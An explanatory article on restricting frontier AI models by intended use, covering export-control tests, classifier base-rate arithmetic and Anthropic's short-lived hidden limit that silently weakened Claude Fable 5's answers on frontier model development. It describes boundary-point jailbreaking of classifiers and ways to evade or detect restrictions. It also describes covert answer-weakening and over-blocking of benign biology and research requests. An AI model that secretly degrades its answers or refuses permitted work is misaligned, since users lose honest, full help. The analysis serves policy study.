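# Restricting access to frontier AI models by intended use

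## What it means to restrict an AI model by its use

An end-use restriction is a rule, public or private, that allows or denies access to a product or service according to what the user intends to do with it. Governments have long applied such rules to machine tools, chemicals, electronics and software with both civilian and military uses. More recently, governments and AI companies have begun to apply them to frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and to the computing power needed to train and run those models. Some restrictions apply to AI research itself. For example, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, limits the help that its model Claude Fable 5 gives with frontier model development.

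The end use of a product or service is what someone uses it for, and the end user is the person or organisation that finally uses it. Concerns about one often don't apply to the other. For example, a respectable hospital can have one worrying project, and a company on a government blacklist still needs software for ordinary tasks such as payroll.

### Four tests for access

A rule can restrict access based on what the item is, where it goes, who receives it or what it is for. Suppose four organizations ask a frontier model for the same help with large-scale training code, which spreads the training of a neural network over several thousand chips and keeps running when some fail. A hospital wants to train a model on its archive of scans. A university group that studies AI safety wants to train models with deliberate flaws to see whether its detection methods find them. A US laboratory that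 competes with the model's maker and a laboratory in China are each preparing their next frontier model. Here is how four simple rules, each based on a single test, would treat these requests.

| Rule | Hospital | University safety group | Rival US laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item: no help with large-scale training code | No | No | No | No |
| Destination: no service to China | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
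| End user: no service to listed frontier developers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| End use: no help with building frontier models | Yes | Unclear | No, but yes to its other requests | No, but yes to its other requests |

The item test is easy to apply because the supplier does not need to know anything about the customer, but it excludes every customer, including the hospital. The destination test requires only a location, so a Chinese laboratory with a subsidiary in Singapore may pass it. The end-user test requires the supplier to establish identity and ownership. Even then, the rival laboratory's accountants lose a tool they were using for accounts, while a hospital engineer can still give the finished code to a friend at a barred company. Export officials call such a transfer diversion, which means that a lawfully sold item or service passes to a forbidden user or use.

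Of the four tests, only the end-use test tracks what people worry about, and only it depends on what the customer intends. The four requests could be worded identically, so the supplier must learn the purpose from another source or trust what the customer says. The university group would be a hard case even for a supplier who knew everything, because training flawed models at scale is both safety research and practice in building large models.

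Actual legal systems mix the tests. In the United States, the Department of Commerce licenses exports of dual-use goods, which *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this work under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The 2018 Act behind the present system has no expiry date, unlike the laws before it. The EAR applies all four tests, through a control list of items, licence requirements that vary by country, an Entity List of named organisations, and provisions on forbidden uses such as work on nuclear or chemical weapons.

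Some legal concepts from export control will matter for AI. A catch-all control is a rule that covers items on no control list when the exporter knows, or the government has told the exporter, that the buyer intends them for a forbidden use or user. The end-use test can therefore cover items that the item test misses. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. If the training code in the example were controlled technology, showing it to a Chinese doctoral student in the university group would count as an export to China, even though the code had never left the campus. A rule can also be based on nationality alone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses one such rule, the US order of 12 June 2026 that barred all foreign nationals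 from two Anthropic models.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which come from banking, require a supplier to establish who a customer is and who owns it. In their basic form, they help apply the end-user test. Only the more demanding schemes also check end use, meaning what the customer will do with the service, and they usually do this by asking the customer.

### Chips, rented computing power and the model itself

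Someone who wants to limit access to advanced AI can do so at three points in the supply chain, each controlled by different people.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Companies such as Nvidia design and sell them, and governments use export licences to decide which foreign buyers may have them. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them. But the seller knows only who bought the chips, perhaps which building they will go in, and very little about what they will compute over the years.

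Many organisations rent computing power instead of buying chips. A cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns the machines and sells time on them. It can cut off a customer at any moment, which a chip seller cannot do after delivery. The provider knows the customer's account, payment details, number of chips in use and hours of use, but does not ordinarily look at the customer's program or data. Governments work through the provider by requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks or a licence for some customers.

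The third place to restrict use is the model itself. Most of the strongest models run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users send requests to them over the internet. The developer therefore receives the text of each request and can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. It can also give different customers different access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sold the model to the general public with automated filters on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It offered the same underlying model, named Claude Mythos 5 and with the cybersecurity filters lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Because the underlying model was the same, an item test could not have distinguished the two products.

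A developer can restrict use this way only while it keeps the model on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone with enough chips can run the model without the developer seeing their requests. RUSI notes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed sharply, with some open-weight models approaching the most advanced models in tests of cyber ability.

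So the developer knows the most about what its product is used for but has the most fragile control over it, while the chip seller knows much less about use but has firmer control. This helps explain why proposals for governing AI often focus on hardware. Anthropic describes computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But verifying that a laboratory has ten thousand chips falls far short of verifying what it does with them.

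### Why AI research became a use to restrict

Export rules on end use developed around weapons programmes. AI research is an unusual addition because universities, hospitals and ordinary software firms do it openly, and most of it alarms nobody. The case for restricting some of it is that if AI models can do much of the work of building AI models, each generation shortens the wait for the next. Researchers call the extreme form of this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes Anthropic's version of that scenario, in which only computing power limits the pace of progress.

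Automated research is one of four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), part of a series the company publishes under its own safety policy. Anthropic feared that rapid research under human control could upset the balance of power within and between nations, and that models with dangerous goals could do unbounded harm if they ran most of the research. It singled out AI research because faster AI progress would bring many other risks forward at once.

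At that time Anthropic rated the risk as very low because its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to automate AI research fully. Part of its evidence was a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether three months of better tooling would probably turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, found this case inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. More seriously, METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially well before full automation. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The possible speed-up matters for use restrictions because a model that doubled the pace of a laboratory's staff, without replacing them, would be enough for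 the laboratory to pull ahead.

Public tests already pointed to fast improvement. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says that by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting signs that its models' ability to carry out automated research was accelerating.

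Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This is a stronger claim than that Claude helped with the work, though people still supervised what it led. Wheatley explains the concern as a shift from AI that "collaborates" with people to AI that makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Anthropic had its own models rate the work, which is an unreliable way to measure the percentage itself. The rise since February is more credible, provided that the raters and the scale stayed the same.

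The figure for code is higher, at over 90% of the code written at Anthropic, according to the company's own account reported by The Decoder. That figure measures Claude's share of the code, not the speed of research. It would be about the same if half of the new code were useless, or if engineers spent their days waiting for experiments to finish.

The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimates ranged from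 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

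These points justify turning a customer away only when combined with a premise about the other developers who would use the model. In February, Anthropic expected the users of Opus 4.6 to include some of its frontier competitors. It also described "acceleration dynamics" as a hard-to-analyse caveat to its finding that overall risk was low. The argument for a restriction is that a developer with weaker safeguards could buy access to a strong model, use it to speed up its own research, and reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less protection around them. The seller would then have made the world riskier, however careful it is with its own systems. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic made a narrower version of this argument about distillation, saying that copying could spread near-frontier capabilities and that somebody might release them without appropriate safeguards.

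One objection is that such a restriction also protects the seller's lead. The argument for the restriction doesn't rule that out, and outsiders can't always tell whether a company is motivated by safety or competition. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and a company could give that reason with either motive.

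### What the evidence must answer

Whether use-based restrictions are worth having depends on four questions. One is whether anyone can tell what a customer is using a model for. A cloud provider knows the customer's name and a developer sees what the customer writes, but each would have to infer the purpose.

Another is whether the people a rule targets can evade it, for instance by splitting a task into harmless-looking pieces, buying through a friendly company or changing supplier. Changing supplier is an old problem in export control. Fergusson and colleagues warn that controls may be ineffective where foreign sources offer the same technology, and may also put US firms at a disadvantage.

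Another consideration is how many permitted uses a rule blocks by mistake or through excess caution. An average can hide large differences between users. Anthropic reported that the filters on Fable 5 were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but the company had arranged for most biology and chemistry requests to go to a weaker model. A biologist would therefore have run into the filters throughout the day, while an accountant might never have noticed them.

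The remaining question is who has the right to decide. A company can choose its customers, and a government can restrict trade in the name of national security, but neither fact settles what they owe the people they exclude. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. If a filter misclassifies the hospital in the example as a frontier laboratory, the hospital needs to know where to appeal.

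## Can purpose be read from a request? The argument and the arithmetic

The case for restricting a model by end use holds only if four premises are true. The harm must depend on what the customer does with the help, because otherwise the supplier could restrict the item itself. The supplier must be able to infer that use. Customers it refuses must be unable to get equally good help elsewhere. The burden on customers it refuses by mistake must be acceptable.

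### Does the harm depend on the use?

In biology, the same request can often serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher could ask this, and so could someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

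This doesn't mean a supplier should try to judge intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The model fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on the safety of its answers rather than the apparent intent of requests. The training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this method made answers to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did.

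That solution suits weapons better than AI research. Detailed instructions for a weapon are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while code that coordinates several thousand chips is dangerous only in some. A supplier that judged only the answer would have to give the training code to everyone or to nobody, as under the item test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 repeats the company's worry about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. By that reasoning, the harm depends on how careful the developer is as well as on the use, and even a perfect detector of frontier model development would not distinguish a careful laboratory from a reckless one.

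### What the supplier can see

A supplier can infer use from the content of requests, the identity of the customer and the pattern of activity over time.

The content of a request is the easiest signal of purpose to obtain, since the supplier already has it, but models respond to it inconsistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents 115 sets of requests that keep the task fixed while the apparent intent changes from benign to ambiguous to malicious. It also tests 20 models on five wordings of each ambiguous request. On average, the models gave safe answers to all five wordings in only 53% of sets and unsafe answers to all five in 21%. In 25%, the safety of the answer changed with the wording. Models could recognise the risk in some of the requests they answered unsafely. When the researchers later asked the models how they ought to handle those requests, GPT-5.4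 often chose a limited answer or a refusal.

The benchmark covers fields such as fraud and cybersecurity, not AI development, and it tests the models themselves instead of separate classifiers. Its results are still a warning, because rewording a request without changing its meaning should not change a judgement about its purpose. Purpose is also harder to judge from content when someone splits a project into parts that each look innocent.

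Identity is harder to fake than a reason given in a request. Wybitul proposes that suppliers refuse ambiguous requests by default and open specific topics to verified users. A basic identity check would cost under $2 per user. It would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. Riskier topics would require a professional certificate, such as one for handling dangerous pathogens. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) similarly propose limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already describes programmes through which cybersecurity and life science users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

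AI research has no established equivalent of a biosafety certificate. A supplier can confirm that an engineer works for a hospital, but not that the engineer's next project is for the hospital. Identity checks also burden honest users. Wybitul points to the risk of surveillance and the risk of excluding researchers in countries where the required certificates don't exist.

A customer's requests over time can reveal a purpose that a single request doesn't. Several hundred questions about the same enormous training run are much stronger evidence than one question about loading data. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the most promising way for cloud providers to watch for misuse is to combine customer checks with monitoring of content and computing use. For example, a content warning that coincides with a spike in computing use could justify inspecting selected records,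 unless the activity fits the legitimate purposes of a verified customer. They doubt that monitoring on the required scale would be legally and commercially viable. Evidence from patterns also arrives only after the supplier has given some of the help, and it misses work that a customer spreads across several suppliers.

### Where frontier model development begins

These signals are useful only if the supplier knows what it is looking for. Anthropic says its target is the development of frontier large language models, the type of system behind Claude. Its examples are pipelines for pretraining (the long initial phase in which a model learns from a vast body of data), distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) argues that the border between this work and other AI research is extremely blurry, if it exists at all.

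A laboratory that trains a model on protein sequences needs a pretraining pipeline and probably distributed training, but its product isn't a language model, so the work falls outside the stated target. Much of the code would be the same if the data were text. A classifier that recognises training pipelines may therefore flag the laboratory, and an engineer could later reuse any permitted code for a forbidden purpose.

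*Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, a blog post by mkotlikov, points out that code for loading data or coordinating several chips does not show a classifier whether the language model being trained will be small or large. Even a reliable measure of size would not reveal a training run's purpose, because a frontier laboratory can use small runs to plan a large one. It can do this because, as Goemans and colleagues note, performance has improved predictably as developers scaled up pretraining.

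Interpretability research, the study of how a trained model computes its answers, can be done without training a model, and most people would permit it. But finding out why a model fails at a task can also suggest how to improve the model, and the requests may concern the internals of very large models.

Purpose is even harder to infer from a request to optimise chip code. Engineers write short routines, called kernels, that make a chip perform common calculations faster. The same kernel can make it cheaper to read hospital scans and to train a frontier model. An engineer who publishes one may have no particular end use in mind, in which case the supplier has no single purpose to infer. Anthropic's example covers chip design but leaves open how to treat the code that runs on the chips.

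Finally, a safety team might study whether removing text about pathogens from pretraining data makes a model safer. The experiment requires a pretraining pipeline, and knowledge about data can also make models more capable. If the team works for a rival frontier laboratory, its request matches the forbidden use almost exactly. But refusing it could leave the rival with weaker safeguards, an outcome Anthropic says it worries about.

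A supplier could make such cases easier by setting a threshold of computing power or by listing the developers it will not help. Either would move the rule back toward an item test or an end-user test, with the same faults. Without a clearer line, researchers have to guess. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the limit; almost none could tell. One commenter on that post reported that Fable 5 had switched to a weaker model during a check of the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

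### How many flags would be right?

Even if the line were clear and the classifier were good, most of its flags could be wrong, because forbidden requests are rare. In a hypothetical case, one request in 10,000 is forbidden, and the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

Out of a million requests, 100 are forbidden and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 permitted requests. Only 95 of roughly 1,095 flags are right, or about 9%. In general:

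share of flags that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p, the base rate, is the share of requests that are forbidden, d is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the classifier caught every forbidden request, only 9% of the requests it flagged would be forbidden. Reducing false flags from 0.1% to 0.01% of permitted requests would raise the share to 49%. Anthropic first estimated that its limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would put its rate of false flags below the 0.1% in this example.

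*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten entries. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate had to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before two thirds of alarms were real. Axelsson thought that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm. *PhreshPhish* (2025) found the same effect in tests on real data. Every model it tested for detecting fraudulent websites did worse as the share of fraudulent sites fell from 24% towards 0.05%.

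Judging whole accounts can change the result substantially, because a frontier developer will ask for forbidden help repeatedly. In an extended version of the hypothetical example, 100,000 accounts each send 1,000 requests a month. One account in 1,000 belongs to a frontier developer, and a tenth of that account's requests are forbidden, so the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. A developer's account receives about 96 flags a month, while an ordinary account receives about one. The table shows the results if the supplier suspends every account that reaches a certain number of flags. The first three rows assume that false flags fall at random.

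| Flags needed for suspension (hypothetical) | Ordinary accounts suspended | Developer accounts suspended | Share of suspensions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 63,200 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 5 | About 360 | 100 | 22% |
| 10 | Almost none | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 10, with false flags concentrated on specialists | About 990 | 100 | 9% |

Suspending an account after one flag would wrongly suspend many users, because a small chance of error on each request adds up over a thousand requests. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports a mild version of this effect, in which detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants than of individual essays because each applicant submits several. Waiting for ten flags almost eliminates the errors. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes this type of policy for network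 security, in which the operator waits for further signals before acting against a user.

The supplier also has to combine the evidence sensibly. If it averages suspicion over all of an account's requests, the 90% that are ordinary can hide the other 10%. *TRACK* (2026), a study of money laundering, found that averaging could dilute sparse evidence. Methods that picked out the most telling transactions preserved this evidence, and their false alarms did not increase as the researchers added ordinary activity.

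The last row of the table drops the assumption that false flags fall at random. Suppose 1% of ordinary accounts belong to engineers who train permitted models, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their requests but makes fewer mistakes on other accounts, so the average false-flag rate remains 0.1%. Each of these engineers collects about 20 flags a month, nearly all of them lose their accounts, and the share of suspensions that are correct falls back to 9%. A threshold of 50 flags would spare them but miss a developer whose forbidden requests made up only 2% of its traffic.

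Errors do cluster like this in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on Anthropic's filters against dangerous chemistry and similar content, reports that the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that better technology can reduce them.

### What a declaration of purpose is worth

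A supplier could instead ask each customer to declare a purpose, but this would block only customers who admit to a forbidden project. Others could keep their access by claiming to work on a hospital project. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. The company added classifiers to stop those "most willing to violate these terms", conceding that a promise alone would not stop them.

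The reply is that a false declaration has consequences even if nobody spots it at the time. A customer who signs one can no longer claim a misunderstanding, so the supplier has better grounds to close the account or sue. Where the law requires a truthful declaration, the lie may itself be an offence. Lying may also be harder for a company than for an individual, because an employee has to sign the declaration and colleagues may know it is false.

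The supplier can also test a declaration against the customer's later requests. If a hospital says it is training a model on scans, then spends a month asking about a vast collection of web text, the mismatch is evidence that neither the declaration nor the requests would provide alone. Declarations are therefore much more useful when the supplier also verifies identity and keeps records.

These advantages depend on being able to penalize whoever lied. A shell company in another country may have no assets or reputation to lose, and even a successful lawsuit would not take back knowledge that a developer had already used. Declarations are likely to deter established firms, which have much to lose, more than the actors who worry suppliers most.

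### Can the customer get the same help elsewhere?

Suppliers differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 19 models 15 biology prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Refusal rates across the models ranged from 49% to 70% depending on the prompt. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 57 of the 100 toxin items and 37 of the 100 benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-flash declined none.

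A model that answers requests a restricted model refuses is a substitute only if it is also capable enough. Goemans and colleagues argue that a weaker model can partly catch up with a stronger one by using more computation per answer. In their example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Users of open-weight models can do this without any supplier's permission.

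A rival at the frontier also has its own model, which is close to the best. A restriction by one company should therefore matter most to developers somewhat behind the frontier, and it can delay them only while no other supplier offers them the same ability. A lasting effect would require the other leading suppliers to adopt similar limits.

### What does a mistake cost?

The harm from a false positive depends on what happens to the request next. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's argument that an answer from Opus 4.8, the fallback model at launch, is far better than a refusal. The fallback does little for specialists such as biologists, who have in effect bought the weaker model.

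Suppliers can flag more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones, as Anthropic deliberately did with its biology filters at launch. In Anthropic's tests, an August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to a weaker model, by about 85%. Health and education questions benefited most. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the people with the most use for the stronger model benefited least.

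Making a safeguard visible can also increase its errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that outsiders can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. But users can't report or work around a mistake they can't see, which makes each hidden error more harmful.

In the hypothetical example, the classifier makes about ten false flags for every correct one. If the correct flag prevents a biological attack, sending ten harmless requests to a weaker model is easy to justify. The same ratio is harder to justify for AI research, where a correct flag may only slow a competitor slightly. Anthropic writes that it remains uncertain how severe the risks of faster AI development are.

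## A company's limit on frontier model development: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a built-in limit on its use for frontier model development. Anthropic had designed it to give weaker help with such work and did not tell users when this happened. Researchers objected within a day. Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden weakening with a visible switch to a less capable model. This is the most direct case so far of a company enforcing an end-use restriction on AI research, although nearly all the figures come from Anthropic.

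### The hidden version

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces Anthropic's original wording, which named three techniques for weakening an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user can't see. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the operator adds to the model's internal activity to push the output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning produces a small set of extra weights that the operator can switch on only for flagged requests. With any of these techniques, the user still receives an answer from Fable 5 that looks like an honest attempt.

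Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It expected the model to behave normally apart from being less effective at this type of work. Anthropic reported in the system card that early prototypes of the limit made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning and show signs of apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

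Anthropic said it set the limit mainly because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The system card also gives a second reason, which has drawn less attention. Anthropic considered whether its model might have hidden flaws and undermine research at another frontier laboratory that relied on it. It judged that most of this risk would come from use by other frontier developers, and it counted the limit among the factors that reduce the risk, because the limit gives those developers less incentive to use Fable 5 for important work. This reason applies equally to careful and reckless laboratories, so it doesn't matter here that a classifier can't tell them apart.

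The limit also enforces part of a contract. Anthropic's consumer terms ban competing products and give developing or training any machine-learning model as an example. Taken literally, that could cover a hospital that trains a model on its scans, but the technical limit was much narrower.

### Two days of objections

Most users had no reason to know about the limit. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and promised to inform users whenever one of them triggered a fallback. Anthropic disclosed the limit on frontier model development only in the 319-page system card. On 10 June, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), crediting Jonathon Ready with spotting it.

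Some critics objected to the limit itself and others to its secrecy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, objected mainly to the secrecy. He wrote at Interconnects that Anthropic was within its power to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, however frustrating they were, but that the hidden limit was the damaging part. thezvi also considered hiding the limit a serious mistake, while accepting that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, even if those reasons were partly competitive.

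Others would have objected to a visible limit too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI. Howard pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the gap between Anthropic and others would grow. The policy analyst Dean Ball thought the policy strengthened the accusation that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly.

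Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hamper the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The limit isn't meant to cover such research unless it involves building a frontier language model. His warning is still reasonable, because much of the training code is the same in both kinds of work and the limit could be applied to medical research by mistake.

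Anthropic reversed course on 10 June. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change and added that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. The next day, Anthropic replaced the relevant passage in section 1.5 of the system card.

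| | Original text, 9 June | Revised text, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same |
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | An Opus model answers, or the user gets a refusal |
| What the user learns | Nothing | Which model answered, or the category of the refusal |
| Estimated reach | About 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No figure |
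| Assurance | The limit "will not affect the vast majority of coding work" | It "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research" |

The revised assurance covers the people who had complained, but it is weaker ("should not" instead of "will not") and no longer includes a number. Anthropic kept its reasons about faster AI development and enforcing its terms, but dropped an opening phrase that justified the limit by recent models' ability to speed up their own development. That phrase was in slight tension with Anthropic's finding, elsewhere in the system card, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, though they can both be true if the speed-up was real but smaller.

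The response to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model automatically answers instead, and a notice names it. Developers whose software uses the API, Anthropic's programming interface, by default get a refusal with a category that tells them which rule stopped the request. They can write their own code to retry with another model or choose automatic fallback.

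Anyone who still describes the limit on Fable 5 as hidden is describing a system that Anthropic ran for only a few days.

### Was there a good case for hiding it?

The security argument for secrecy is that it hinders automated jailbreaking, which uses trial and error to find inputs that get past a model's safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute in which an attacker submits many versions of a prompt, keeps those that the classifier does not flag, and varies them further. When fallbacks are visible, the attacker can see whether each attempt worked. If Fable 5 instead returns slightly worse training code, the attacker has to run the code and judge whether its faults are deliberate, which is slow and expensive to do thousands of times.

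The post then asks why Anthropic did not also hide its cybersecurity filters, since the company considers cybersecurity misuse at least as serious a danger. One possible answer is that hidden errors do more harm in cybersecurity. If Fable 5 falsely reported no flaws in a hospital's network, the hospital might leave a real flaw unfixed. A laboratory that receives poor training code loses time and money, and it would probably find the fault when the code ran badly.

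Commenters on the post disagreed about whether secrecy would work against a determined laboratory. One argued that Chinese developers would soon work out the pattern and treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another replied that someone who has never seen the full model's work on AI research has nothing to compare a weakened answer with. But a laboratory could instead give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same hundred tasks and look for the type of work on which Fable 5 loses its usual lead. It would know to look because Anthropic had disclosed the limit. The test takes money and expertise, so secrecy would work better against a doctoral student than against a frontier laboratory.

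One argument against keeping the limit secret is that users would not know to report its mistakes. Users of earlier Claude models complained about mistaken refusals, and according to the post, those complaints made the classifiers more precise. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit without outsiders noticing, because users who saw worse answers would not know whether the limit had grown or the model had got worse.

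The effect on trust is harder to measure, but a hypothetical calculation shows who would have reason to worry. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are bad and every weakened answer is bad. If the limit affects 0.03% of traffic, it causes about 0.6% of all bad answers, so a typical user who suspects a bad answer was deliberately weakened would nearly always be wrong. For an engineer with 30% of requests flagged, the limit would cause about 90% of the bad answers. Neither user could check, so even people unaffected by the limit would come to suspect it.

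There is some evidence that this happened to AI safety researchers. Some friends of the post's author couldn't tell whether the limit covered their work, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. If the model makes researchers more productive, this hesitation slows their work even when the classifier would not have affected their requests. The evidence comes from a day of conversations among acquaintances, so it shows that people were worried but not how much research they lost.

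Visible fallback removes most of these problems, though attackers can again see when it happens. The user who saw Fable 5 switch to Opus 4.8 while checking a paper's mathematics said the work was still good and that they wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. The mistaken switch did little harm in that case, but it suggests that ordinary users can't detect a weaker answer by its quality, which is why the notice matters.

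### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some biology requests that are very likely benign. It called these requests a "safety margin" when it explained its biology filters in August 2026. Biology requests range from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. A classifier that began blocking exactly where dual-use research starts would miss some dangerous requests, because skilled attackers make their work look like ordinary science. Anthropic therefore sets the boundary closer to the harmless end, and users whose requests fall within the margin get the weaker model.

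At launch, the margin covered almost all of biology, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months. The company later rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that harmful and dual-use requests still triggered it. This update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

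In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a smaller group. Neither version shows what share of harmless requests the classifier still blocks, or how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities. When a supplier permits a use it previously prohibited, fewer requests are flagged even if the classifier is no better at distinguishing between them. At the same time, Anthropic was using a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor.

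Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" also changed. In August it counted harmless requests inside the safety margin as false positives. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, it used the term for uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and mentioned the deliberate blocks separately. A company that leaves deliberate blocks out of its count will report fewer errors, even though its users have just as many requests blocked.

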